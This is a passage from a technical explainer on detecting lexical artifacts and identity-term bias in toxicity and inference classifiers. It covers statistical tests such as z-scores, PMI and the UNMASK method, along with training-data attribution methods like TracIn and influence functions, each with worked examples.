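"Gay" comes first on every measure. "Mexican" and "black" nearly tie on z, although comments with "Mexican" are far more likely to be toxic. They nearly tie because z depends on both the distance from the base rate and the square root of the number of comments. The toxicity rate for "Mexican" is 12.0 percentage points above the base rate, 3.4 times the 3.5-point gap for "black". But "black" appears in almost ten times as many comments, and the square root of that ratio is 3.1, so the two factors almost cancel. An exact binomial calculation, which is more accurate for small counts, brings the words even closer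 together. For either word, chance would produce so many toxic comments only about once in 11,000 tries.

So z indicates how confident a developer can be that a link exists, but it is a poor measure of how strong the link is. In a larger collection of the same kind, the toxic share could plausibly be from 15% to 30% for "Mexican" and from 11% to 15% for "black". A classifier that learned only these rates would raise its score more for "Mexican", but it would raise the scores of more harmless comments in this collection for "black" (976, compared with 91).

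Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn developed a related measure for political texts in *Fightin' Words* (2008). It divides the log odds ratio by its standard error, roughly √(1/toxic with w + 1/harmless with w). According to *Weighted log odds ratio*, a page in an online textbook, the method also adds prior counts from a background collection, which makes the scores for rare words more stable. Without the prior counts, "Mexican" scores 4.2 and "black" scores 4.0.

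### Searching a whole vocabulary

If a program tests thousands of words, some will look suspicious by chance. Gardner and colleagues allowed for this when they searched SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They tested 28,000 words and divided their significance level of 1% by that number, so a word needed a z-score of about 5 to pass. In the Wikipedia data, "gay" and "homosexual" would easily pass that threshold, but "Mexican" and "black" would not. If a developer tested only the five words in the table, the threshold would be about 2.9, and "Mexican" and "black" would pass too. Complaints and identity swaps are therefore useful even to someone who can search all the data, because testing a short list of words makes weaker links detectable.

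The z-score is also less reliable for rare words because the formula assumes a large n. The one-off misspelling would have a z-score of 3.1, higher than that of "blind", even though a comment picked at random has nearly a 10% chance of being toxic. The problem is worse when the label is rare. Requiring a minimum count or using an exact test avoids it.

Gardner and colleagues found many more suspicious words in SNLI than a search by PMI would find. The two with the highest z-scores for the "neither" label were "for" and "to", which are so common that even a slight imbalance is unlikely to be chance. PMI would rank them far down the list. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) reports similar results for 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or harmless. Both PMI and Gardner's score ranked "is", "the" and the full stop highly, along with "trash".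 A developer can confirm that such words are linked to a label in the data but may struggle to say where the links came from.

Statistics can also help find the words associated with a group, but someone needs to check the results. In *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024) used a normalised form of PMI to link words in online comments to the groups that annotators had marked. For Muslims, "muslim" and "islam" scored above 0.80, but "world" scored 0.71 and "europe" 0.70, both higher than "mosque" at 0.65, so no cut-off could keep "mosque" and exclude the other two. They chose 0.6, which selected 751 words across all the groups. A classifier trained with those words masked had an F1 score of 0.55 for toxicity, compared with 0.64 for one trained without masking, so some of the masked words were probably useful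 for the task.

### Is every linked word an artifact?

Gardner and colleagues argue that in tasks that require understanding language, any link between a single word and a label is suspect. They call a task a competency problem if no word on its own gives any information about the label:

p(label | w) = 1 / number of labels, for every word w

The word "amazing", for example, appears mostly in positive film reviews, but people also use it sarcastically or after "not". A competent reader works out the sentiment from the whole sentence. A model that relies on "amazing" alone has learned how often reviewers use the word in praise, but not how sentences express opinions.

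They also offer a simple account of how such links get into data. Suppose a word is equally common under two labels, but whenever someone collecting examples comes across the word with the second label, they reject the example with probability r and draw another. The word's conditional rate for the first label becomes:

p(first label | w) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.1, the rate is 52.6%, which gives a z-score of about 0.5 for a word that appears in 100 texts and 5.3 for one that appears in 10,000. Collecting more data the same way makes the link easier to detect but doesn't remove it. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody literally collects data like this, but the formula describes the outcome of many real habits.

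"Amazing" goes with positive reviews because it expresses a positive opinion, so its link to the label isn't necessarily a bias. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives the example of reviewers who like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" are linked to positive sentiment. The review stays positive if we replace "pizza" with "movie", but probably not if we replace "amazing" with "greasy". We can't distinguish the two words by counting, but only the link to "pizza" is likely to disappear among people with different tastes.

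Eisenstein also shows that a word can affect the label even when the two are not linked in the counts. Suppose that half the sentences with "not" are negative ("not good") and half are positive ("not bad"). "Not" then has a conditional rate of 50%, a PMI of 0 and a z-score of 0, yet removing it reverses the meaning of every sentence. He concludes that nobody can identify a harmful link from counts without knowledge of the task.

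Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn this kind of knowledge into two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that a text with the word and the label would lose the label if another suitable word took its place.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a text with neither would gain the label if someone added the word.

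A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, so a model should use it together with the words around it.

Unlike the director's name, "gay" can affect the correct label, because some people use it as an insult. If we replace "gay" with "tall" in one of those insults, the comment may become harmless, so the word is sometimes necessary for the toxic label. It is not sufficient, since "I am a gay man" is not toxic. A classifier that ignored the word would miss some abuse, while one that treated it as sufficient would flag harmless comments, which is the error Dixon and colleagues set out to fix. When an identity swap changes the score, the change is therefore a fault only if the correct label stays the same.

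Joshi and colleagues point out that, for words that are sometimes necessary, a developer has to compare texts that share the word but have different labels, and the results depend on how those texts were chosen. They ran such a test for another cue, the number of words two sentences share. When two sentences shared most of their words but the second didn't follow from the first, RoBERTa was right 56.2% of the time in a specially written test set and 93.6% of the time in ordinary data. The special set contained grammatical constructions that are rare in the training data, so these, rather than the shared words, may cause part of the gap.

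Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept Gardner's premise but argue that it rules out too much. In their toy set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once under each label, so no single-word statistic finds a link between a word and a label. A model could still memorise the pair "very good" and get "not very good" wrong. By Gardner's reasoning, links between labels and pairs of words, or longer combinations, must be suspect too. Removing all these links would leave nothing in the data to learn.

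Gardner and colleagues partly concede the practical point, writing that "amazing" is helpful if the goal is to classify reviews accurately, and a distraction only if the goal is to test understanding. For a developer tracing a bias, their z-score is best used to list words for someone to check. A narrower rule works better for identity terms. Zhang and colleagues require only that the identity a comment mentions should not predict its label, which allows insults to remain linked to toxicity. Under this rule, the right comparison is the base rate rather than an equal split between the labels, so p₀ is 0.096 in the table.

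### From a link in the data to reliance by the model

All of these statistics come from the data alone. To check whether words with high z-scores affect a model's predictions, Gardner and colleagues gave trained networks single-word inputs. On SNLI, the 50 words with the highest z-scores for a label raised that label's predicted probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 with the lowest. On a much smaller inference dataset, with a different network, the difference was 2.2 points. Single-word inputs are unnatural, as they note, and a network may treat the same word differently in a full sentence.

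Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, used real sentences instead. In SNLI, 2,368 of the 2,381 training examples containing "nobody" are labelled contradictions. If a model relies on such a word, it should be more accurate on test examples with the word's usual label than on the others. They took the 50 words most strongly linked to each label, pooled the test examples containing them, and calculated how often shuffling the model's right and wrong answers would produce such a large difference in accuracy. For RoBERTa models trained on SNLI and on a set of duplicate questions, the probability was below one in a quadrillion. On a third set, where the words were less skewed, the probabilities for the three training runs were 0.006, 0.024 and 0.053.

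This test needs adapting for toxicity classifiers. It assumes that an unbiased model would be equally accurate on both groups, which is reasonable if the labels are about equally common. But toxicity classifiers often miss a large share of toxic comments while wrongly flagging few harmless ones, so lower accuracy on the toxic comments with "gay" could hide a strong reliance on the word. A developer would have to compare the accuracy gap for "gay" with the gap for unskewed words. Even then, the cause could be something else that those comments have in common. Serrano and colleagues also found that much of the models' bias remained after they reweighted the data to weaken the links.

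### How UNMASK tests for reliance

Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, searches the data for patterns and then tests the model, without anyone having to name the patterns first. Their main test, published in August 2026, used MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI.

GPT-4o read 5,000 training examples in batches of 40 and proposed patterns that might be linked to a label, each with a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example. For instance, the negation rule checks whether the second sentence contains any of 21 words such as "never", "not" and "don't". Another language model, Qwen3-32B, compared each rule's description with its results and sent faulty rules back for rewriting. After checks and the removal of duplicates, 172 of the 625 proposals remained.

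The researchers then ran every rule on all 5,000 examples and applied Fisher's exact test to 70% of them. The test starts from a table of four counts, which splits the examples by whether they contain the pattern and whether they have the label. It calculates how likely a table this lopsided would be if the totals stayed the same and the labels were assigned at random. Unlike the z-score, it remains accurate for small counts.

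Testing 172 rules against three labels takes 516 comparisons. Dividing 5% by 516, the same kind of correction that Gardner and colleagues used, would require a p-value below 0.0001. UNMASK uses the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method. A program sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and accepts every result up to the last one that satisfies:

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

Here k is the result's position in the list. This correction is meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the accepted results, whereas the stricter one limits the chance of even one false alarm. In the published settings, the largest accepted p-value was 0.004. Accepted patterns had to pass again on the remaining 30% of the examples, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both tests. The researchers merged patterns that tended to occur together and kept the ten with the best combination of odds ratio, precision and coverage.

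The earlier steps examined only the data. The first check on the model used examples that contained a pattern but did not have the label linked to it. If a model treats negation as a sign of contradiction, it should wrongly predict "contradiction" more often when the second sentence contains a negation than when it doesn't. All ten patterns passed this check for both BERT and RoBERTa.

That still isn't proof of reliance, because sentences with negations may differ from others in many ways. GPT-4o therefore rewrote examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The rule itself confirmed that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B labelled the new version without seeing the intended answer. If either check failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. For each accepted pair, the researchers calculated the change in the probability of the linked label:

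Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

A pattern counted as confirmed if the average probability fell by more than three percentage points and a paired t-test gave a p-value below 0.01. A person checked 100 accepted edits from the inference and toxicity data and judged that 94 had kept the correct label and 98 had removed the pattern.

### What the edits confirmed

Nine of the ten patterns were confirmed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. These verdicts were the same in three training runs of each network. The table shows half of the patterns.

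| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio | Share of the label's examples | Average fall, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.5 | 88.5% | 15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.3 | 9.1% | 11.1 | Both |
| Negation in second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | 31.6% | 7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is" or similar in first, "no" or "none" in second | Contradicts | 5.4 | 4.2% | 6.8 | BERT only |
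| "Always", "all" or "every" in first, "never", "none" or "no" in second | Contradicts | 10.0 | 1.0% | 7.4 | Neither |

The pattern with the strongest link in the data was the only one that the edits did not confirm for either network. The largest effect came from a very common pattern with a modest odds ratio, so a developer who ranked the patterns by odds ratio would have started with the wrong one. But the lack of confirmation is weak evidence that the networks ignore the most strongly linked pattern, because only 27 edited pairs were available for it, which gave about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. Its average fall of 7.4 points was larger than for two of the patterns confirmed for BERT. The three patterns confirmed only for BERT are better evidence that models can differ, because both networks were tested on the same edits and RoBERTa's predictions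 moved by less than three points.

On two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, the search found words such as "excellent" and "terrible", as Gardner's critics would expect. Their odds ratios averaged about 5. Five patterns in one set and eight in the other had enough examples to test on BERT. None passed the test, and the average falls were 0.3 and 0.7 points. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the method correctly avoids flagging words that express the sentiment.

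From the small change, I would conclude only that BERT didn't need the word "terrible". It may still rely heavily on sentiment words in general. An edit that removes "terrible" has to leave the review negative, so other words must still express the opinion, and the IMDB reviews, which average 231 tokens, usually contain plenty of them. The result also comes from just one network and one training run.

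The toxicity results also call for caution. On the online comments collected by Borkan and colleagues, the edits confirmed all ten patterns for both networks. Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, a fall of 67 points for BERT. Those words express toxicity just as "terrible" expresses a negative opinion, yet they passed the test that the sentiment words had failed. The edits therefore measure whether a model relies on a pattern, but someone who knows the task still has to decide whether it should.

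### Identity terms and insults

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) did poorly on the same toxicity data. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults, and none named any of the eight identity groups that annotators had marked. UNMASK's ten patterns included terms for six of the eight, missing only "male" and "female", even though the language model was not given the annotators' group labels.

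The difference follows from how PMI is calculated. Comments that mention homosexuality are toxic 28.4% of the time, against a base rate of 8.0%, which gives a PMI of 1.8. An insult whose comments are toxic 90% of the time has a PMI of 3.5. With hundreds of insults in the vocabulary, identity terms may not appear until far down the list. The comparison somewhat understates PMI's usefulness, since a developer could read more than ten words or remove known insults first, as *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* did with its highlighted words. UNMASK also groups related words into a single rule, so several religions or ethnic groups count together and a moderate skew is easier to detect.

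Ravuru and Srivastava then used both lists to repair BERT. With one method, UNMASK's patterns raised accuracy on the lowest-scoring group from 59.0% to 71.8%, while words that had a high PMI and passed the same statistical tests raised it to 68.2%. With another method, plain PMI reached 69.3% and UNMASK 66.0%. A more complete list of identity terms thus helped with only some repair methods.

### What rules and edits miss

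A rule can count words, measure length or compare two sentences, but nobody can write a simple one for sarcasm, tone or subject. If a classifier penalises a style of writing with no fixed vocabulary, UNMASK won't find that bias. A rule may also be narrower than its description. In one published example, GPT-4o reworded a negative sentence about Nepalese temples to say that they "cannot" use a form that is "unknown". The sentence was still negative, but the edit passed because the rule's list of 21 words doesn't include "cannot". If BERT responds to "cannot" as it does to "not", such edits make BERT's reliance on negation look smaller than it is.

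Edits can also make a classifier seem to rely on a pattern more than it does. When a comment contains several suspect patterns, GPT-4o tries to remove them all at once, and the whole change in score is attributed to each pattern. For BERT, removing terms for sexual orientation lowered the toxicity score by 49 points on average, but some of those edits probably removed an insult too. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe their figures as upper limits. In a stricter version that removed one pattern at a time, all ten toxicity patterns except interjections still passed for BERT.

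Sample size also limits the search. In a sample of 5,000 Wikipedia comments, half of them toxic, about 87 would contain "gay", 81 of them toxic, so a search would almost certainly find the word. About six would contain "Mexican", too few for a reliable result. About 41 would contain "black", but its odds ratio of 1.4 is below UNMASK's minimum of 1.5, so the search would reject it at any sample size unless a rule combined it with more skewed words. A developer who has had complaints about "Mexican" or "black" should count the word in the full data and test it directly.

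## Finding the training examples behind a prediction

Training data attribution scores each training example by its contribution to a particular prediction. A developer then reads the highest-scoring examples to see what they have in common. A keyword search for "gay" in the Wikipedia data returns 868 comments, but it can't show which of them raised the score of "I am a gay man". The simplest attribution methods are little more than a keyword search, while the most compute-intensive take thousands of training runs.

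### Similar words and similar meanings

BM25 is a standard search-engine formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query:

BM25 score = Σ idf(w) × tf × (k + 1) / (tf + k × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

The sum runs over the words in the query. tf is the number of times the word appears in the training text, and idf is a weight that is larger for rarer words. The constants k and b, often about 1.2 and 0.75, limit how much a text's score rises from repeating a word or from being long. In one common version, "gay" has an idf of 5.2 in the Wikipedia data, compared with 0.7 for a word that appears in half the comments. A search for "I am a gay man" would therefore put comments with "gay" near the top.

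BM25 uses neither the labels nor the classifier, so it returns the same list of examples for a classifier that relies on the word "gay" and one that ignores it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues found that BM25 was better than their own method at finding passages that state a fact, but worse at finding passages that affect a language model's predictions. Their method also takes much more computation.

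Comparing the classifier's internal representations of the texts at least takes the model into account:

similarity = h(training text) · h(test text)

Here h is the list of numbers the classifier computes for a text just before its final layer. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The nearest neighbours by this measure can include paraphrases that share no words with the test text.

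A training text that resembles the test text may still have had little effect on training. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) showed that in a simple logistic classifier, a training example also has more influence if the model fits it badly and if the rest of the data does little to constrain the relevant weights. A near-copy of the test sentence has almost no influence if the classifier already gets it right with near certainty. In a classifier for handwritten digits, some training images of a 7 even made the model less likely to recognise another 7.

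### Following the training steps

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, moves the model's parameters w a small step after each example z:

new w = w − η × ∇ℓ(w, z)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and the gradient ∇ℓ(w, z) lists the slope of the loss on z for each parameter. The step also changes the loss on a test text z′:

fall in loss on z′ ≈ η × ∇ℓ(w, z′) · ∇ℓ(w, z)

If both texts pull the parameters in the same direction, the product is positive and the step lowers the test text's loss. Suppose a toy classifier with one parameter initially gives every comment containing "gay" a toxicity score of 0.5, then takes one training step on a toxic comment with a learning rate of 0.1. The slope of the loss is −0.5 for both texts, so the formula predicts that the loss for labelling "I am a gay man" toxic will fall by 0.025. The actual fall is 0.0247, and the score rises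 to 0.512.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, add up these falls over all the steps that used a given training example. If a program measured each fall exactly, the totals for all the examples would add up to the whole change in the test text's loss during training. But that would mean choosing the test text before training or storing the model after every step. Their practical method, TracIn, uses a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

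TracIn(z, z′) = Σ ηᵢ × ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′)

The sum runs over the checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting models, warns that using selected checkpoints may make the scores less accurate.

Garima and colleagues call training examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. Whether an example is a proponent or an opponent depends on the label the developer gives the test text. If the classifier wrongly flags "I am a gay man" as toxic, the developer should calculate the loss as if "toxic" were the correct label, so that the proponents are the training examples that pushed the model towards its mistake. With the true label, those examples would be opponents.

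In one demonstration, a classifier that sorts Wikipedia articles into 14 categories correctly labelled Manuel Azaña, a president of Spain, as an office holder. The three strongest opponents, meaning the training examples that pushed hardest against this prediction, were all labelled as artists. They were articles about a poet and a pop singer who were also politicians, and a musician whose father was a politician. The labels were correct, but the examples linked political words to artists.

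### Estimating the effect of removing an example

TracIn takes the training set as fixed and follows the parameters over time, while the methods before it measured the effect of changing the training set, as the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains. The best known of those is the influence function, an estimate of how a prediction would change if the developer removed one training example and retrained the model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to modern machine learning. The derivation has four steps:

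1. Training finds the parameters θ that minimise R(θ), the average loss over n examples. At the minimum the slope is zero, so ∇R(θ) = 0.
2. Give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training now minimises R(θ) + ε × L(z, θ), where L is the loss on that example. Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n.
3. The minimum shifts by a small amount Δ, and the total slope there must again be zero. After the shift, the slope of R is about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, a table of how fast the slopes change. The extra weight adds about ε × ∇L(z, θ). Therefore HΔ + ε × ∇L(z, θ) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −ε × H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).
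4. A prediction f changes by about ∇f · Δ, its own slope times the shift in the parameters.

Setting ε to −1/n gives the final formula:

change in f after removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

Once the toy classifier has trained on all 868 comments containing "gay", it gives each of them a score of 498/868, or 0.5737. The slope of the loss on a toxic comment is 0.5737 − 1, or −0.4263. The slope of the prediction and the Hessian both equal 0.5737 × 0.4263, or 0.2446. The estimated effect of removing one toxic comment is therefore:

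(1/868) × 0.2446 × (−0.4263 / 0.2446) = −0.00049

That is a fall of 0.049 percentage points. Retraining without the comment gives 497/867, which is also 0.049 points lower. Removing one harmless comment would raise the prediction by 0.066 points.

Papers differ in what a positive score means, so anyone using published code should check which convention it follows. In Koh and Liang's convention, a training example with a positive score raises the loss on the test text. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the method to text classifiers and uses a different convention, in which removing an example with a positive score would make the model less confident in its prediction.

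### The Hessian and its substitutes

The Hessian describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction around the trained parameters. Removing one training example shifts the parameters very little in directions where the loss on the other examples curves sharply, but can shift them a long way where it is nearly flat. Suppose we build the same toy classifier for "Mexican", which appears in 116 comments, 25 of them toxic. Removing one toxic comment lowers the prediction by 0.68 points, 14 times as much as for "gay", mainly because far fewer comments constrain the parameter.

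The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a BERT network with 110 million parameters, that is about 12 quadrillion entries, or 48 petabytes at four bytes each, and inverting the matrix would take even more computation than filling it in. Also, developers usually stop training before a network reaches a minimum, so the loss may curve downwards in some directions, and the derivation no longer holds. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix that never gives downward curvature, and to add a small constant λ to its diagonal, a step called damping.

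Koh and Liang avoid writing out the table at all. A program needs only the product H⁻¹∇f, which it can calculate once per test text and then combine with the gradient of each training example. An algorithm called LiSSA approximates that product by repetition:

rᵢ = v + (I − H) × rᵢ₋₁

Here v is the gradient of the test prediction, I is the identity matrix, and r starts at v. The program scales the loss so that H is no larger than I. In the toy classifier, H is 0.2446, so its inverse is 4.09. If r starts at 1, it reaches 3.90 after ten rounds and 4.08 after twenty. A real network may need thousands of rounds for every test text.

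K-FAC takes a different shortcut by treating each layer separately. The gradient of a layer's weights is the product of the signals entering the layer and the error signals coming back from the output. K-FAC assumes that the two vary independently, so it can replace one huge table with two small ones, one for each kind of signal, and invert those. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights, and its full table would have about 348 billion entries. The two small tables have about 1.2 million between them. A refined version, EK-FAC, keeps the directions given by the small tables but measures the curvature along each direction directly. Both methods ignore interactions between layers. Once a program has built the tables, it can reuse them for every test text.

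Chang and colleagues needed a method that takes even less computation to search 365 million passages for the sources of predictions by a language model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TrackStar, first divides each entry of a gradient by the typical gradient size for that parameter, so that a few erratic parameters don't dominate. It then uses a random projection to compress the billions of entries into 65,536 numbers while roughly preserving dot products. Next, it corrects for directions that many gradients share, as a substitute for using the Hessian. Finally, it scales each gradient to a length of one. A passage's score is the dot product of its processed gradient and the prediction's.

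The third stage suppresses whatever the test prompts have in common. Chang and colleagues added it because their prompts had fixed wording, which the top results tended to imitate. In a search for bias, if every test sentence contained "gay", this stage would also suppress the effect the developer is looking for. The test set should therefore cover several identity terms and include sentences that have none.

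### Learning from many training runs

Datamodels dispense with gradients. A developer trains hundreds or thousands of models on random subsets of the data, records each model's prediction for the test text, and fits a linear formula:

prediction ≈ c + Σ aᵢ × (1 if example i was in the subset, otherwise 0)

The coefficient aᵢ is the score of example i. If each subset contained about half of the 868 comments, a toxic comment's coefficient would be about 0.098 points, twice its influence score, because the training set would contain half as many other comments.

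This approach makes no assumptions about slopes or minima, but it requires many training runs. An ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as there are examples, so 12,000 examples at five minutes per run would take at least 1,000 hours. A regression that assumes most coefficients are zero can use fewer runs. Chang and colleagues rule the approach out for pretraining large language models, where even one run takes a great deal of computation. TRAK, a method from 2023, needs only a handful of trained models. It treats each network as linear in its parameters, compresses the gradients with a random projection, and applies a correction much like TrackStar's third stage.

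### Why single scores don't add up

Nobody would call a comment that shifts a prediction by 0.049 points the cause of the skew. The natural next step is to add up the estimates for all the toxic comments containing "gay", but the sum is much too small:

| Toxic comments removed | Actual fall after retraining, in points | Sum of single estimates | One Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
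| 50 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 249 | 17.1 | 12.2 | 17.3 |
| 498 | 57.4 | 24.5 | 46.0 |

Each single estimate assumes that the other 867 comments stay. As toxic comments are removed, each remaining comment makes up a larger share of the set, so each further removal has a greater effect. With all 498 gone, only harmless comments are left and the prediction falls to zero, but the sum of the estimates would leave it at 33%.

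*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) examines this problem in simple classifiers. The sums usually understated a group's effect but ranked groups in nearly the right order. The paper also describes the correction in the last column, which recalculates the Hessian for the remaining examples, then takes one step towards the new minimum. The correction is more accurate but requires a new calculation for every group.

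Scores for individual training examples work best when only a few examples are responsible for a prediction. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 children from a hospital data set of 20,000 patients. Three of the four remaining children had returned to hospital. The classifier then misclassified many other children. For one such error, each of the four was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. In a toy classifier trained on those four children alone, removing one of the three who had returned would lower the predicted chance of returning from 75% to 67%. If 498 toxic comments caused a skew, no single comment would stand out as much.

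Near-copies cause a related problem. If an insult appears 50 times in slightly different forms, deleting one copy changes almost nothing, so each copy can get a low influence score even though the 50 together strongly affect the prediction. TracIn avoids this by scoring each copy on the steps in which the model trained on it, but its top results may then be 50 versions of the same insult.

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, choose a varied set of examples instead. Their method repeatedly picks the example that most reduces the uncertainty about the prediction left by those already chosen. A second copy of an insult adds little, so the method picks something else. However, the scores have no sign and don't depend on the labels, so the list could include both harmless and toxic comments with "gay", which the developer would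 have to sort afterwards.

A skew like the one in the Wikipedia data is a property of a group of comments, so a ranked list of individual comments is mainly useful for identifying the group. If 70 of the top 100 contain "gay" and are labeled toxic, the developer can count all such comments in the training data and retrain the model without them as a test.

### Aiming at a bias instead of one prediction

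The top examples for "I am a gay man" may include short insults that have nothing to do with gay people, because such comments raise the score of any short sentence. A developer can filter them out by tracing the difference between two sentences:

influence on the gap = influence on "I am a gay man" − influence on "I am a tall man"

Suppose that removing a general insult from the training data would lower both scores by 0.03 points, while removing an insult containing "gay" would lower the first by 0.05 and the second by 0.01. The general insult has no influence on the gap between the scores, and the insult containing "gay" accounts for 0.04 points of it. Subtracting the two effects works because influence estimates are linear, and it also works for gradient products.

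The same derivation applies to any measure that changes smoothly with the parameters. Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, replaced the single prediction with a measure M of unfairness over a whole validation set:

influence of example i on M = −∇M · H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, θ)

A positive value means that giving the example more weight would widen the gap between groups. A program calculates H⁻¹∇M once, then takes one dot product for each training example, so tracing a gap over thousands of comments takes little more computation than tracing one prediction. The researchers applied this to BERT classifiers trained on the comments from Borkan and colleagues, comparing comments that mention Muslims with all the rest. They then estimated, without retraining, how the model would change if they dropped the most harmful examples.

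They used two measures. Demographic parity compares a classifier's average scores for the two groups. Equality of odds makes the comparison separately for toxic and harmless comments and adds the two gaps. Equality of odds is better for tracing unintended bias. In the data from Borkan and colleagues, comments that mention homosexuality are toxic much more often than the rest, so even a perfect classifier would have a large gap in demographic parity. Removing the examples behind that gap could make the classifier worse. A developer concerned only with false positives can use just the gap for harmless comments. Both measures use average scores because a yes-or-no decision at a threshold has no useful slope. As a result, they can miss a gap that appears only at the threshold a website uses.

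### Tracing a bias in word vectors

Some skews come from pretrained word vectors, as may have happened with "bisexual" in Perspective. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, estimated how much each document in a collection contributes to the bias of GloVe vectors, the type that the early Wikipedia classifiers loaded. Their main example used 20 years of New York Times articles and a test of whether science words lie closer to male words, and arts words to female ones:

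g(word) = mean similarity to male words − mean similarity to female words

bias = (mean g of science words − mean g of arts words) / standard deviation of g

Removing a document means subtracting its counts from the table of neighbouring words that GloVe learns from. The researchers treated all other parameters as fixed, which splits the Hessian into a small block for each word. For each document, a program then has to recalculate only the vectors of the test words whose counts change.

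Brunet and colleagues checked these estimates by removing sets of articles and retraining, because the effect of removing a single article is smaller than the difference between two training runs on identical text. The estimates closely matched the retrained vectors. Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, 0.07% of the collection, reversed it. In a smaller collection from Simple English Wikipedia, removing the ten documents that contributed most to the bias reduced it by 40%. A faster search based on word counts, using a form of PMI, picked ten documents whose removal reduced it by only 4%.

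A reader could see why most of the top articles affected the bias. Those that increased it included obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all of them men. An article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy was among those that reduced it most. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms, so a search for those words would have missed them.

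However, many of the top articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists. A few articles can easily move a rare word's vector, and the bias measure averages over only a handful of words, so the large effect of removing 0.07% of the articles is partly due to a weakness of the measure. Using this method to find which documents place "bisexual" near insults would raise the same problem if the word were rare in the collection.

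### Finding veiled insults with a few examples

Han and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, used attribution to search for false negatives, in this case veiled insults. These avoid abusive words, as in jokes based on stereotypes, and Perspective tended to score them as harmless. Han and Tsvetkov had no access to Perspective's training data, so they trained a BERT classifier to imitate it on 12,000 social media posts. Of these, 8,000 were harmless, 2,000 were openly offensive, and 2,000 were veiled insults labeled harmless because Perspective had missed them. This classifier caught only 1.2% of veiled insults in a test set.

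The researchers then used 100 other veiled insults as probes. For each probe, they ranked the training posts by how much they had led the classifier to label it harmless. They then ordered the 10,000 posts with a harmless label by their average rank across all the probes. If the method worked, mislabelled insults would be near the top of this list.

| Ranking method | Veiled insults in the top 500 | In the top 2,000 |
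|---|---|---|
| Random order | 100 | 400 |
| Similarity of representations | 162 | 570 |
| Training loss alone | 267 | 775 |
| Influence function | 259 | 806 |
| TracIn | 290 | 961 |

Reading the top fifth of posts in TracIn's ranking would uncover nearly half of the hidden insults. Results with only 20 probes were almost the same, so a few dozen user reports could be enough to start a search. But ranking posts by training loss, which needs no probes, did nearly as well in the top 500. Much of the benefit therefore came from identifying posts that were hard for the classifier to fit. The top posts also didn't always resemble the probe. For a probe that demeaned women, TracIn's top result was an insult about gay people.

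A fifth of the posts labeled harmless were veiled insults, and a developer would probably have to read far more posts to find each one in ordinary data. The results explain the imitation's errors, but they can't show which comments in Jigsaw's own data led Perspective to make the same mistakes.

### Layers, outliers and cost

Developers often calculate gradients for the last layer only, since it has few enough parameters to store. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argue against this for networks that were trained as a whole. All texts use the same last-layer weights, so most training examples get large scores that mostly cancel out, and the important examples no longer stand out. The constant offsets that networks add in each layer cause the same problem. In a small news classifier, 102 offsets contributed more to the total size of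 the gradients than the other 21,120 parameters the researchers counted, even though the offsets changed much less during training. Yeh and colleagues therefore leave the offsets out.

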